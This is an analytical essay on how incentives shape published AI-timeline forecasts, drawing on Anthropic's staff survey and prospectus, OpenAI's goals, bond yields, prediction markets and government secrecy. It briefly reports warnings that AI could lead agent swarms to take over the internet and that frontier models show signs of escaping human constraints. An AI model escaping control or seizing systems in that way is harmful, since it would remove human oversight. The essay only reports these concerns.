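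The sample of 1,334 employees is good evidence of what insiders believe because it is about a quarter of the workforce Anthropic had when it listed in November and covers every department, not just the few people journalists quote. But it measures the share of employees who expect something, not how likely they think it is. An employee who thinks the chance is 55% counts the same as one who thinks it is 99%. An analyst can reasonably conclude that most of these employees have a median year of 2030 or earlier for a Nobel-level discovery, but can't tell whether that year is 2027 or 2030.

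Anthropic published the survey on 16 October, ten days before it made its share-offering documents public. This looks like a good test of Dye's model, because nobody outside the company was waiting for the results, and a company about to sell shares would surely want investors to know that its staff expect enormous progress.

The rest of what Anthropic published that day fits a sales pitch less well. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that junior positions were a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. An investor might like that ratio, but a politician worried about jobs would not. Anthropic may have wanted governments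 to take the prospect of mass automation seriously, or its economists may simply have published what they found. Two months is also a normal amount of time to analyse and write up a survey, so the ten days don't show much by themselves.

Park notes that the survey report repeatedly warns readers not to treat employees' answers as the company's plans or official outlook. The warning is accurate, and a careful lawyer would want it included during a share offering, but readers are likely to forget it. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) advised people to ignore expert predictions and look instead at what was happening inside Anthropic, whose present "may be your future". The survey, however, is itself a collection of predictions by employees who own a great deal of the company's stock.

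### What Anthropic told the government and what it told investors

Anthropic gave an official forecast in March 2025 in *Anthropic's Recommendations to OSTP for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the White House science office. The company said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as a system that would match or exceed Nobel laureates in most disciplines, use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and work by itself for days or weeks on a hard task. The submission gave no probability, but it included both a definition and a date, which most company forecasts do not.

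Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that describes its shares to investors, is dated 26 October 2026, when that window was opening. An investor might have wanted to know whether Anthropic thought powerful AI had arrived, was about to arrive, or would be late. The passages that journalists quoted most don't answer this. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's belief that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with more effect than electricity or the internet. This is a huge claim, but it gives no date by which it could be proved wrong.

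Anthropic had a good legal reason to leave a dated forecast of powerful AI out of its prospectus. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. US law shields listed companies from some lawsuits about forecasts that prove wrong, provided they label the forecasts and add meaningful warnings, but the shield doesn't cover initial public offerings. A dated forecast was therefore riskier for Anthropic in the prospectus than almost anywhere else. The company would have had reason to omit the date whether or not it still believed in early 2027, so outsiders can infer very little from the omission about what it believed.

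The filing is similarly vague about danger. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, but that sentence gives no probability or timeframe. Amodei has been more specific elsewhere. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) presents the filing's wording alongside his personal estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. In September 2026, he also warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

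The length of the filing's risk section is a poor measure of the company's candour. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, and a chart that Mills published puts them at 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing. But a company lists risks partly to protect itself, since a shareholder will find it harder to sue over a danger that the prospectus described. Each additional risk makes the company safer from lawsuits without telling anyone how likely the risk is.

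In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems in controlling AI as routine engineering. In his view, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

Nolan also found what may be the closest thing to a forecast in the filing. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", or have AI do the work of improving AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He quotes Anthropic as saying that its models already write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research. A company wouldn't build its business on this if it thought self-improving AI was thirty years away, so the plan suggests a short timeline,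 though it doesn't commit Anthropic to a specific year.

Despite the warnings in its prospectus, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, and its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Investors may have ignored the warnings as legal boilerplate, or some may have taken them as proof of how powerful the product is, and the share price doesn't show which.

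### OpenAI's dated goals

OpenAI has been more willing to give dates for its plans. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced internal goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said the effort might fail completely. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal for the intern and was still aiming for the researcher by March 2028.

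A company may sensibly set a goal that it has only a 30% chance of meeting on time, because an ambitious target focuses effort. Anyone who recorded OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 as its median forecast would therefore be guessing. OpenAI also set the intern goal, decided what counted as an intern and announced that it had succeeded. Still, a dated goal exposes a company to embarrassment in a way that "within a few years" does not, because people will notice if March 2028 passes without anything that resembles an automated researcher.

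OpenAI followed this in November with measurements in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

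These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Researchers presumably delegate work that they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate on all research tasks of that length is probably lower. The doubling since March understates how much the agents improved if researchers began delegating harder tasks, but overstates it if they learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

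OpenAI did not have to publish the weak 25% result. Doing so may make its strong results more believable, and may also calm anyone who fears that automated research has already arrived. According to the report, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than the list price, but the company could sell that computing power to customers instead. Using so much of it internally is better evidence that OpenAI finds the agents useful than a statement that it does.

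### A safety case that rested on sixteen people

AI companies' safety policies tie extra precautions to how far AI can automate research, so their safety reports have to estimate this. Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 staff for its February 2026 risk report, and METR criticised this in its review of the report.

Answers from sixteen people can't reveal much about a company with thousands of employees. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and they had all given the same answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic also chose to survey so few people. In separate research published in May 2026, METR noted that the company had used surveys of fewer than 20 people in the documents accompanying Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and then a 130-person Slack poll for its Mythos model. By August, Anthropic was able to get 1,334 employees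 to answer questions about the economy.

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, and a larger survey would not have solved that problem. METR asked 349 technical workers, most of them outside the AI companies, and the median answer was that AI let them do tasks three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the median fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. This is partly because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of several days, even though nobody needed the dashboard.

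Even the lower figures may be too high. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know about that result, gave lower estimates of value in the new survey than any other group. METR recommends that AI companies survey enough people, ask about value instead of speed, and put the question to managers or productivity researchers. METR's own sample has weaknesses too, since only about 2% of the people it emailed took part.

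Employees who overestimate how much AI speeds up their work make AI research look faster than it is, which would make the company's models look more dangerous and its business more impressive. If Anthropic concludes from a survey of its employees that research has not sped up enough to worry about, inflated answers make that conclusion safer, because the true speedup is even smaller. But the choice of which 16 people to survey could easily matter more than the inflation, and a company that would have to take extra precautions if estimates were high has a reason to prefer low ones.

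The speed-up that Anthropic reported in August 2026 was a little lower than METR's estimate for October, which is consistent with a modest understatement by Anthropic. Some of the difference may be real progress between the two dates, but one would expect a company that always exaggerates to report a higher figure than METR's.

### Hype and its opposite

Many critics think that AI companies announce short timelines to raise money, and the companies do have that motive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand before the offering. The company can pay for this only if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep supplying cash, and both depend on people believing that much more capable AI is coming soon. Short timelines may also help with recruiting, since talented researchers would rather join a company that is about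 to make history.

Companies also have reasons to play down short timelines, and Anthropic listed several for its investors. It warned that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The company thought it might face investigations, selectively applied rules, or worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Nolan's account of the filing's political risks also includes possible nationalisation. A government is much more likely to seize a company it believes is about to build a decisive technology than one that sells a useful chatbot.

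A company that speaks frankly about fast progress can also lose allies. Anthropic grew out of a community that fears advanced AI, and it is now losing early allies there, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). It would probably lose more if it told them that dangerous AI was a year away and that the company planned to build it anyway.

The staff survey is the best available evidence on whether Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. Of the employees who answered, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If short timelines were only marketing, employees who use the company's unreleased models should be more sceptical than their chief executive sounds. The result makes it very unlikely that the leaders are promoting a belief that hardly anyone inside the company shares.

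The survey doesn't rule out exaggeration by a year or two. At Davos, Amodei predicted Nobel-level models by early 2028 at the latest, but the survey asked employees only about 2030. An employee who privately expected 2030 would have answered yes while thinking that Amodei's date was too early. Employees also own shares, hear their leaders' arguments every week, and in many cases joined because they already agreed, so their sincerity is weak evidence that they are right.

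Anthropic gave the government a date only about two years away, and in its best-known statements to investors it gave none. This doesn't fit the simple model in which a company tells investors an early date and regulators a late one. Liability explains why the prospectus gave no date. The 2025 submission to the government asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a vast expansion of electricity supply for AI, and a short timeline made both requests seem more urgent. Because governments can help companies as well as regulate them, a company can also be accused of hype for a forecast it makes to officials, just as it can for one it makes to investors.

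Company leaders' track record also limits how much they can have hyped their forecasts. Todd found that their forecasts were only slightly too optimistic over 18 months in which nearly everyone else underestimated AI progress. If leaders had routinely given dates several years earlier than they really expected, their forecasts would have been much less accurate, unless their real estimates were far too late.

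On balance, hype better explains the language companies use and the results they choose to publish than the dates they forecast. Most leaders probably believe roughly what they say about timing. In safety documents, companies are more likely to understate than exaggerate, because a high number could oblige them to do something expensive. An analyst who applies a standard "hype discount" to everything a company says would therefore correct some of its statements in the wrong direction.

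Company hype would also have little effect on a well-constructed average. If 5 out of 100 published forecasts came from company leaders, and each leader gave a date two years earlier than they believed, the mean would move by about five weeks. Hype matters much more when a reader sees only the leaders' forecasts, which is common because a chief executive's prediction makes the news and other forecasts usually don't.

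## Why investors and governments keep forecasts private

People expect the head of an AI company to share a view about the future of AI, but they don't expect this of a hedge fund or an intelligence agency, and both usually have good reasons to stay quiet. But investors and governments act on their forecasts when they buy shares, lend money or change the rules, and outsiders can see some of these actions.

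### Trading first and publishing later

An investor gains little from a correct forecast that everyone else shares, because prices already reflect it. Suppose an investor expects AI to do most office work by 2030, and thinks a chipmaker's shares, which now cost $100, will be worth $150 once other people agree. Publishing the forecast before buying would raise the price the investor has to pay. A large fund may need weeks or months to build its holding, so it has reason to keep its forecast private for that long.

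Once the fund owns the shares, it has a reason to publish its forecast. It earns about 8% a year if the share price takes five years to reflect the forecast, but 50% if a persuasive essay shortens that to one year. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2016) describes small investors who do this with bad news, betting against a company they consider overvalued and then publishing their research so that its shareholders sell. *Advertising Arbitrage* (Kovbasyuk and Pagano, 2022) shows that an investor who has found several mispriced assets does best to advertise only one and put extra money into it.

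"Talking one's book" is traders' term for promoting a view that would raise the value of what one already owns. It need not be dishonest, since people usually buy things because they believe in them. But it probably leads investors to publish most of their forecasts after they buy, and to focus on things that markets trade, such as chips and electricity. These forecasts probably also stay uncorrected after investors stop believing them. A fund that sells its AI shares because it now expects slow progress no longer gains from what others think of AI, so it may never announce that it changed its mind.

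Investors can also bet on slow progress, but betting against shares is riskier than owning them, and many funds' rules forbid it. Most investors with money in AI therefore gain from optimism, so the forecasts they publish probably have earlier dates than their private ones. Some investors who expect very early dates may keep quiet because they are still buying, which would shift published forecasts later.

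The founder of the best-known fund run by an AI forecaster reversed the usual order by publishing his forecast before investing on it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, at about the same time as he was starting an investment firm. The series called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By summer 2025 his fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in six months, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Billions Flow to New Hedge Funds Focused on AI-Related Bets* (2025). An investor with little capital loses little by publishing first, and can attract clients if the forecast becomes famous.

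US rules require managers of more than $100 million in listed shares to disclose those holdings every quarter. Outsiders can use these disclosures to check whether Aschenbrenner's investments match what he predicted, but a list of shares doesn't show when he now expects AGI.

Investors who publish forecasts usually own assets that the forecast would help. Benaich, whose annual report predicted "AGI 2027", invests in AI start-ups. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, argues that AI may be "bond-bullish over the medium term", meaning good for bond prices. It cites independent research that supports this view, so the argument may well be right. Analysts should record what a forecaster owns, but excluding everyone with a stake would leave few investors in the sample.

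### Revenue projections and data-centre spending

Companies that raise money privately show investors revenue projections, and some of these reach the press. The Information reported in February 2025 that Anthropic expected revenue of as much as $34.5 billion in 2027. That spring, news outlets reported that OpenAI projected more than $100 billion for 2029. Sceptics pointed out that these sums were well below Microsoft's revenue at the time and seemed small for companies that expected to automate most intellectual work within a few years.

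The projections turned out to be inaccurate. Todd estimates that by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. A company that expects AGI in 2027 still has to show investors figures they will believe, so it may leave AGI out of its projections. It might also plan to use its best AI for its own research at first, which would bring in no revenue from customers. A modest projection is therefore weak evidence that a company privately expects slow progress.

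Spending has an advantage over speeches as evidence because large listed companies have to report it whether they expect AGI or expect AI to disappoint. The probability that it is published is therefore close to one. In June 2026, a bond investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) put capital spending on AI at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and expected it to approach $1 trillion in 2027.

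If companies spend $800 billion in one year on equipment that lasts five years, and they want a 10% annual return, the equipment has to earn them about $211 billion a year after running costs. They plan to spend more the next year, so they must think it quite possible that AI will become far more valuable than it is now.

A company can invest heavily in AI without thinking AGI is likely. For example, a company that would lose $100 billion if AI disappoints and gain $1 trillion if it succeeds should invest if it thinks the chance of success is above about 9%. Much of the spending could also pay off without AGI if ordinary businesses use much more AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026) combine AI spending with industry forecasts in an economic model and infer expectations of high but very uncertain economic growth (cited in Andrews and Farboodi, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, July 2026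 version).

### What interest rates should reveal

A few executives decide how much to spend on data centres, whereas millions of people and institutions influence interest rates. The best-known attempt to read an AI forecast from interest rates began as a forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. They noted that real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) were low even on loans of 30 to 50 years. They argued that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or market prices were badly wrong.

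*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) considers two kinds of transformative AI: one that does what people want and makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and one that causes human extinction. Either prospect should raise real interest rates.

If people expect to be far richer in 2040, an extra dollar then will matter less to them than an extra dollar now. They therefore save less and want to borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save, which also raises rates. An analyst can therefore use interest rates to measure how strongly investors expect drastic change without knowing whether they are hopeful or afraid.

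The simplest formula for this, which economists call the Ramsey rule, is:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption between years. The term ρ is people's impatience, which includes the risk that they won't be alive to spend their savings. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries are used to. Growth of 30% gives a real rate of 31%, which would be unprecedented.

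Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using bond yields and professional forecasts from dozens of countries. When forecasters raised their expectation of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates tended to rise by between 0.2 and 1 point, and by 0.53 on average. The relationship was consistently positive, but changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in how rates changed, so other influences can easily hide the effect of ordinary changes in growth. They hope the effect of transformative AI would be large enough to detect.

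They argue that share prices are a worse gauge because extinction would make shares worthless, while a boom might make them rise sharply. A boom could also lower the average share price, since higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits. Governments might also seize the winning company, or it might not be publicly traded.

The same theory can be used to estimate how large a signal to look for. Investors will pay little today for the chance that a bond matures after human extinction, when nobody is left to collect, or amid limitless wealth, when they hardly need the money. If they see a chance p of either outcome before the bond matures in T years, its price falls to roughly 1 − p times what it would otherwise have been, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/T.

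| Chance of extinction or limitless wealth before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year real rate | Rise in 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors believed that drastic change within 30 years was as likely as not, the 30-year real rate would rise by only 2.3 points. It would jump to 31% only if they were nearly certain. Low rates are good evidence that investors are not widely convinced AI will transform everything soon, but they are quite compatible with investors giving it a one in ten chance of doing so.

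### The reading in late 2026

The 10-year real rate on US government debt was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. If AI explained the whole 1.3-point rise, the formula above would imply about a 12% chance of extinction or limitless wealth by late 2036. If the rise instead reflected only faster growth, it would correspond to an extra 1.3 percentage points of growth a year under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, or 2.5 using the average that Chow and colleagues measured.

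Investors as a group don't share the expectations of Anthropic's staff. In the company's August survey, the median employee's beliefs implied 17.1% growth in 2030. If investors were sure of that growth rate and expected it to last, the 10-year real interest rate would be above 13%. Employees can't raise the rate that far themselves. Their $232 billion of Anthropic shares is less than 1% of the $32 trillion market value of US government debt, so even if they bet everything they had, the price of that debt would mostly reflect other people's beliefs.

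AI probably doesn't explain all of the 1.3 points. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the rise in 10-year yields between February and September was in real rates, so higher expected inflation wasn't the main cause, but several other causes remain possible. Technology companies sold almost $220 billion of bonds in the first seven and a half months of 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025 (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). Lenders have limited money and want higher returns before they buy more bonds. The US government is also borrowing about 6% of GDP this year.

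Demand for AI companies' bonds has been so strong that the gap between their interest rates and the government's has hardly grown. The analyst Ed Yardeni, quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that the government has had to pay more interest instead. If so, AI is raising interest rates because companies want to borrow, which differs from the explanation Chow and colleagues gave. Rates could rise this way even if savers had no particular view about AGI.

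Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) lists AI borrowing as one of many pressures and emphasises US government debt most. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) concludes that long-term rates are high because of deficits. When AI shares fell sharply after the November midterm elections, the interest rate that markets expected for the ten years starting in 2036 did not fall, although it should have if AI had been holding it up. However, one week is a short test, and investors were worried about permits and regulation for data centres, which is different from doubting that AI will improve quickly.

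### Objections to reading forecasts from bonds

The theory assumes that growth makes extra money less valuable to people. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that some growth gives people more of what they already have, while some gives them new goods. Chow and colleagues cite work by Trammell on why this difference matters. If AI invents treatments that add decades of healthy life, a rich person in 2040 may still badly want more money, and so has good reason to save today. Real rates also wouldn't respond to a boom if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours. In both cases, fear of extinction would still raise real rates.

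Fear of a bad outcome short of extinction lowers interest rates. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that AI brings limitless wealth and another 10% chance that it halves their own consumption, perhaps because they lose their jobs. With σ at 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone whose consumption has halved. The bond therefore gains as much value from the bad outcome as it loses from the good one, and its yield doesn't change. Investors could expect AI to upend their lives without that belief affecting the 10-year rate.

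Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks, although good news about AI should have raised them. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier.

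Taken literally, their basic model implies that the average release made investors expect slightly lower growth, or a slightly lower chance of an extreme outcome. Other explanations are consistent with optimism about AI. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026) point out that faster growth raises the government's tax revenue far more than its spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more, because investors would be more confident of being repaid. That could lower the yield even while growth expectations rose. AI may also enrich wealthy people who save much of their income and want safe investments.

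The releases may not have moved yields much. After Andrews and Farboodi corrected for the number of maturities they tested, the results from their main method remained statistically significant over 15 trading days either side of a release, but not over 30 days. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around releases of open models, which anyone can download. For open and closed releases combined, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

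However, improved public finances can't hide a very strong belief in imminent transformation. At most, they can remove the extra return that investors now demand for the risk of lending to the US government, which can hardly be close to seven percentage points when the entire real yield is below three. Investors' fear of personal ruin could cancel out their expectation of abundance only if it were almost as strong.

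Some investors may hold short AI timelines but be unable to profit from them. Someone who bets against 30-year bonds gains about 26% if their real yield rises by one percentage point, but only if other investors change their minds before the bettor runs out of money. An investor who expects extinction has even less to gain from winning. Chow and colleagues left open the possibility that markets were wrong, and their argument doesn't distinguish investors who considered AI and dismissed it from those who never thought about it.

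### Insiders on prediction markets

Traders can bet more directly on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where they buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, like the release of a named AI model by a certain date. An insider who knows the launch date can make money within days without publicly giving their name.

OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, according to a February 2026 Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not reveal who the employee was or what they had bet on. The data company Unusual Whales had also flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, on events including the launches of OpenAI's video generator Sora, GPT-5 and its web browser. In the 40 hours before the browser launch, 13 accounts that had never traded bet about $309,000 on the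 right outcome. Some of the flagged traders may have been lucky or well read, since the analysis relied on patterns such as new accounts and large bets.

US prosecutors charged a Google employee in June 2026 over bets that had won him more than $1 million on Polymarket, according to *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026). His alleged advantage seems to have been data about what people search for. The case suggests that some technology workers trade on company secrets, but it is not evidence about AI progress.

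Polymarket's chief executive has defended the way his market gives people a financial reason to disclose what they know, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. So far, AI insiders appear to have disclosed mostly product schedules. An employee may know a model's launch date and can trade on it, but a contract on AGI by 2035 would lock up the employee's money for years, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Trades on launch dates can move the public's expectation of a release by days or weeks, but they probably have almost no effect on published AGI timelines.

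Government secrets leak in the same way. Prosecutors have charged a US soldier who allegedly turned $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and Polymarket has referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identified 152 suspicious accounts in markets on military events. It warns that if speculators can spot such bets as they happen, "so can militaries and intelligence agencies around the world".

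### Secrecy about sources and methods

Governments have information about AI that the public lacks. The US and UK AI safety institutes, for example, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Intelligence agencies may also know about projects in rival countries. Publishing a forecast based on an intercepted message or a source inside a foreign laboratory could reveal how the government got the information, so the safest choice is to keep the forecast private.

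Officials sometimes have to act on private information, which reveals part of it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that in the week of 30 November 2026, US officials urged organisations to replace their encryption faster because of discoveries about the cryptography now in use, but did not publish the discoveries. Anthropic had published results on a different kind of cryptography that same week, and Britain's cybersecurity agency had to explain that the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's results.

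The officials had a reason for secrecy, because describing the weakness could help attackers find it. They also said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders learned that officials had become more worried, but not when they expected anyone to break the encryption.

The advice is compatible with a wide range of dates. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has proposed adding the number of years data must stay secret to the number of years the switch will take. If the total exceeds the number of years until attackers can break the old encryption, the organisation is already too late, because attackers can copy the data now and read it later. A hospital that must protect records for ten years and needs five years to switch should hurry even if the break is 14 years away. An analyst who took the officials' urgency to mean they expected a break in 2027 could be wrong by more than a decade.

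A government that had alarming evidence about AI might also introduce new rules or emergency spending without explaining why. But it would often be hard to tell this from ordinary politics.

### Fear of panic and of rivals

Officials sometimes keep a forecast private because they fear the public's reaction. In March 2020, President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that he had played down the coronavirus and still liked to do so, "because I don't want to create a panic". Officials seldom explain on tape why they are reassuring people, and no comparable statement about AI is public. If officials do think this way about AI, they would be more likely to withhold forecasts of early AGI than of late AGI, since early dates are more likely to cause panic.

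A forecast can also alarm a rival government. If the United States announced that it expected to build AGI by 2029, China might spend more on AI, steal more American technology or threaten American data centres. If the United States announced that it expected China to build AGI first, it would reveal its own weakness. Both risks give governments a reason to keep forecasts of early dates private, though a government that wanted to deter its rivals might exaggerate its progress instead.

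When people stop publishing on a subject, their silence can reveal that they are keeping a secret. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. He could notice the change because those scientists had published regularly before. Governments have never regularly published dated forecasts of AGI, so nobody can notice them stop.

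### Forecasts that support a policy

Governments do publish predictions that help justify what they want to do. The clearest documented example is from October 2002, when US intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and a shorter version for the public. The classified estimate already contained errors, and the public version left out many of its caveats and disagreements. A Senate committee compared the two in 2004 and concluded that the changes had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

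Outsiders saw both documents only after a war and an official inquiry. For AI, they have just the public statements. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

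The party controls the journal closely, so senior officials must at least have been willing to let readers see the warning. That is informative because many Western commentators had assumed that Chinese leaders considered such risks a distraction. But the essay gave no date or probability, and it appeared in an argument for global governance of AI, which China has long promoted. Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency had said the country would speed up its AI legislation. A warning about extinction supports both policies, and it would also suit China if the warning persuaded Americans to slow down while they were ahead.

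The essay could still be sincere, since a government that really feared losing control of AI would write the same thing and want the same laws. An analyst could count it as evidence that people near the top of the party take rapid AI progress seriously, but it gives no year, so the analyst would have to invent one to include it in an average of forecasts.

### Official forecasting programmes

Some governments collect forecasts stated as probabilities, and what they release depends on the programme. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of US intelligence, ran a public forecasting tournament on world events. Researchers published detailed results, which are the basis of much of what people now know about good forecasting. INFER, a later public site built to inform US policymakers, posted its crowd's forecasts, including some about AI.

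The intelligence agencies also ran a prediction market for staff with security clearances. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found the market more accurate than analysts' written reports. The public could therefore learn how accurate the market had been, but could not see most of its forecasts. Britain has a similar internal platform called Cosmic Bazaar. According to The Economist, about 1,300 officials had made some 10,000 forecasts on it by April 2021, but the government does not routinely publish them.

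A finished forecast can also go unpublished for political reasons. About every four years, US intelligence published *Global Trends*, an unclassified report on the coming decades. In August 2025, the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that it was closing the group that wrote the report. It said the draft of the next edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. The office did not publish the draft, so outsiders can't judge that accusation or learn what the draft predicted about AI.

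The British government's *AI 2030 Scenarios* report describes five possible futures, from one in which AI disappoints to one with highly capable autonomous systems, but doesn't say how likely each is. Officials can use the scenarios to test their plans against different outcomes. Without probabilities, however, the report can't be included in an average of forecasts and is hard to prove wrong.

There is no public forecast from the US, British or Chinese government that gives probabilities for when AGI will arrive. Classified forecasts may exist, but they could be earlier than the public average, later, or about the same, so an analyst has no basis for adjusting the average in either direction. There would be so few of them that they would hardly change a mean that counted each government once, though the evidence behind them could matter far more.

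The US Congressional Budget Office's long-range projections imply a view of AI, although they aren't about AI. The office publishes them on a regular schedule, whether the news is good or bad. Its baseline has government debt rising from 100% of GDP to 172% by 2055, according to Lustig, Kung and Paron. They calculate that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year would hold the debt near 124%. The office's central projection therefore does not include an AI boom on the scale that Anthropic's staff expect. Congress uses that projection to plan taxes and spending, whatever its members or the intelligence agencies privately think about AGI.

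## What public forecasters gain from publishing

Few people earn money directly from publishing an AI forecast, but forecasters may gain attention, funding or a reputation for accuracy, and many want to warn others. These motives influence who publishes and which date they give, so they can cause both selection and shading.

### Attention favours early dates

A prediction that AGI will arrive next year is more newsworthy than a prediction that little will happen for forty years. *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* both put AGI at about 2027, and each has its own website. It is hard to name a forecast of AGI in the 2050s that has reached as many people.

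The date that spreads can also be earlier than the forecasters' own estimates. Far more people saw the title of *AI 2027* than the front-page footnote in which the team disclosed that their median dates were somewhat later than 2027. Within months of publication, Kokotajlo put his median at the end of 2028.

Attention also distorts how people judge forecasters afterwards. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) discusses this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. The public looks back at old forecasts mostly after something extreme, such as the 2008 financial crisis, so a person who always predicts calamity can look better than a skilled forecaster. If AI causes a disaster in 2028, journalists will look for people who predicted it, but they probably won't look for people who correctly predicted an uneventful year.

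### Warnings emphasise early dates too

Someone who wants to warn the public has a legitimate reason to write about early dates. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2035. Governments would have years to prepare for the later date but would have to start now to be ready for the earlier one. The researcher might therefore write mostly about 2028 without believing AGI is likely by then.

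Many readers will mistake the scenario for a prediction. If 2028 passes without AGI, which is 90% likely if the researcher's probabilities are right, those readers may ignore the next warning. Publishing the full set of probabilities would help, but it is hard to write a gripping story about a 10% chance.

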